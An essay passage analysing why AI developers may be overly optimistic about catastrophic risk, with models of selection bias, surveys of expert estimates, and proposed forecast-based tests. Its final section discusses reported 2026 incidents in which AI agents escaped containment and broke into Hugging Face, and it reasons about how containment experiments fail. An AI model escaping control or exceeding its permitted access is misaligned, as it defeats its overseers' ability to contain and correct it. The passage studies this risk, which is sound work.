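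Incentives can also change beliefs, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, worried that a company's culture and shares might distort an employee's views. In the comments, an Anthropic employee said that owning shares had little effect on their decisions and that friends and colleagues influence people far more. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. If either influence makes employees more hopeful, it will bias their estimates as any other optimism bias would, but the bias should shrink in people who give up the shares or leave that social circle.

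Worry can even make a developer move faster. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a company that believes it is safer than its rival becomes more eager to get ahead as the possible catastrophe gets worse. For the founders who thought that taking part would lower the risk from 20% to 18%, those two percentage points matter more if the disaster would be bigger. So the company that goes ahead fastest may be the most worried one, and its crucial mistake may be about its rival.

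The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who was never complacent about the atomic bomb, may have made a mistake of this kind. In 1939 he realised that such a bomb might be possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on one, and his disclosure set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

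Carlsmith thinks the only good reason to try to build superintelligence now is that somebody else may build it anyway. But a commenter on the blog post about responsible employees found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think their own company would use its power better than whoever replaced it. They can't all be right. As with Van den Steen's founders, employees could favor their own companies without being optimistic in general, if each person joins the company they trust most.

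### Do developers know more than their critics?

The model assumes that the system would do equal harm whoever built it. But one company may have found a better way to control it, and outsiders may not know. If the true value averages −1 but varies between companies with a standard deviation of 1, as much as the errors do, companies with estimates above zero would build systems worth −0.08 on average. Those systems would be almost harmless because part of the companies' confidence would be justified. The companies would still overestimate the value of their systems by 0.92 on average.

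Private information is therefore a good defence for some developers, but they can't tell from their confidence alone how much of it that information justifies. The information may also be hard to share. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues describe scientists who are deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery and can't explain it to outside voters without revealing it. An AI company has a similar problem with its unpublished methods, though it could show them to a few reviewers who promise to keep them secret.

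Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how it might go wrong. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were the least worried. Learning about the ideas may have made researchers more worried, or researchers who were already worried may have been more likely to study them. Either way, an unworried expert may not have come across the arguments.

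Developers also read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably share many errors. Shared errors make it less likely that somebody builds the harmful system, as we saw earlier, but they make it riskier to act on the companies' average estimate. If half of the variance in the five companies' errors is common to all of them, the chance that their average favours the system rises from 1% to about 10%. Over many unrelated decisions, we could distinguish a shared random error from a lean, because the error would sometimes make estimates too hopeful and sometimes too gloomy, but in a single decision about superintelligence the two would look the same.

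Developers could also correct for the curse themselves. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that acting only on your own estimate is irrational. Your choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably saw reasons for caution. Suppose 15 scientists must each decide whether to publish a discovery that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each judges it correctly 75% of the time. If the discovery is bad and they act on their own judgement, there is a 99% chance that somebody publishes it. Rational scientists who judged the discovery good would publish only about 15% of the time, which lowers the chance to 43%. A majority vote would lower it to 2%.

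This defence fits AI developers poorly. They can see that rivals are already building, so they don't have to interpret others' inaction. Many also think their choice matters most when someone else acts, because they expect to build AI more safely than their rivals.

### Following people's beliefs

One way to test the explanations without waiting for a catastrophe is to compare people's risk estimates before and after they join an AI company, as suggested earlier. If people join partly because random errors made their estimates too hopeful, new and independent evidence should make them more worried on average. In the model without a lean, a company that decides to build starts with an estimate of +0.53, and a fresh estimate would average −1. If the job makes people hopeful, recruits should become less worried instead.

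Researchers would also need to follow people who turned down similar jobs, because news about AI changes everyone's estimates. They would have to keep questioning employees who leave, or the average estimate would fall whenever a worried employee resigned. A recruit might grow calmer after seeing good safety work that outsiders hadn't seen. The test would also miss people who were too optimistic before they joined and stayed that way.

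*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that repeatedly questions the same experts. The panel could serve this purpose if the institute recorded when members took or left jobs at AI companies and when they received shares.

A few people have already publicly recorded their starting beliefs. Before joining Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith wrote that the kind of technology it was building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that he worried more about AI escaping human control than most people there seemed to. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and safety committee in September 2026. Axios quotes him as expecting humanity to lose control permanently if companies build superintelligence without better ways to align it. If both men were much less worried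 in two years, it would be worth asking why, but two people are too few to show a general pattern.

### Asking people without a stake

Another test is to compare developers' estimates with those of people who gain nothing from AI, and so far it does not suggest that developers are unusually hopeful. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Several industry leaders have given much higher figures, though often for a broader range of disasters.

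Outsiders' estimates of the risk can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most. Safety researchers also have a stake in the answer, since their funding depends partly on others taking the danger seriously. A fair panel would be a random sample of qualified people, paid the same whatever they concluded.

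Researchers should also compare outsiders' estimates with those of everyone who considered building AI, including those who decided against it. In the model, companies that go ahead are more hopeful than an unbiased outsider, with or without optimism bias. But the average estimate across all five companies is −1 without the bias, the same as the outsiders', and +0.5 with a bias of 1.5. Researchers could approximate this comparison by asking many people about a dangerous experiment before anyone has decided whether to run it.

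### Checking forecasts that have come due

The most practical test is how well developers predict smaller safety problems. Each time a company finishes training a model, its staff could estimate the chance that outside testers will break the model's safeguards within a month. They should do this even for models the company later decides not to release.

Testers can attack the safeguards of shelved models as well as released ones, so an AI company could check its safety forecasts for both, which is usually impossible for rejected factories. Forecasts that were too optimistic only for released models would suggest selection, while equal overoptimism about both groups would suggest optimism bias. The forecasts should be confidential, because a company that published them would have a reason to make its products look safe.

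Deadlines for safety work could supply more data. Carlsmith mentions a complaint that Anthropic trained a new class of models before it had defined certain warning tests, despite a commitment in its safety policy. He had not looked into it in detail and thought the company's choices might have been reasonable. One late task is little evidence, but a long list of promised and actual dates would show whether developers underestimate how long their safety work will take, as Buehler's students did with their theses. An outsider would still have to rule out promises that a company made mainly to reassure the public.

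Developers who forecast today's models well might not forecast superintelligence well. They get plenty of practice with a chatbot because testers can break its safeguards hundreds of times and report what happened, but they may get none with a system that can take control the first time it escapes.

### What can we learn from the 2026 escapes?

If OpenAI's engineers had written down the chance of an escape before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, we could count their estimate as one resolved forecast. But we can't tell from a few such incidents whether the forecasters were biased.

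Suppose a company considers 100 experiments with powerful agents and runs the 20 that look safest, each with an estimated 1% chance of an escape. If those estimates are right and the experiments are independent, there is an 18% chance of at least one escape and a 2% chance of two or more. A single escape could easily be bad luck. Two would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low, but would not show why. The engineers might have underestimated the danger of all 100 experiments, or they might have overestimated some and underestimated others, then run the ones they underestimated. They might also have known that the true risk was higher and gone ahead to keep up with a rival.

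To separate these explanations, the company would have to examine the 80 experiments it rejected, perhaps by running some of them with much stronger containment. It would also have to report the experiments in which nothing went wrong, which rarely make the news. If several companies relied on the same kind of containment, one shared mistake could cause escapes at all of them, and those escapes would then provide little more evidence than a single failed forecast.
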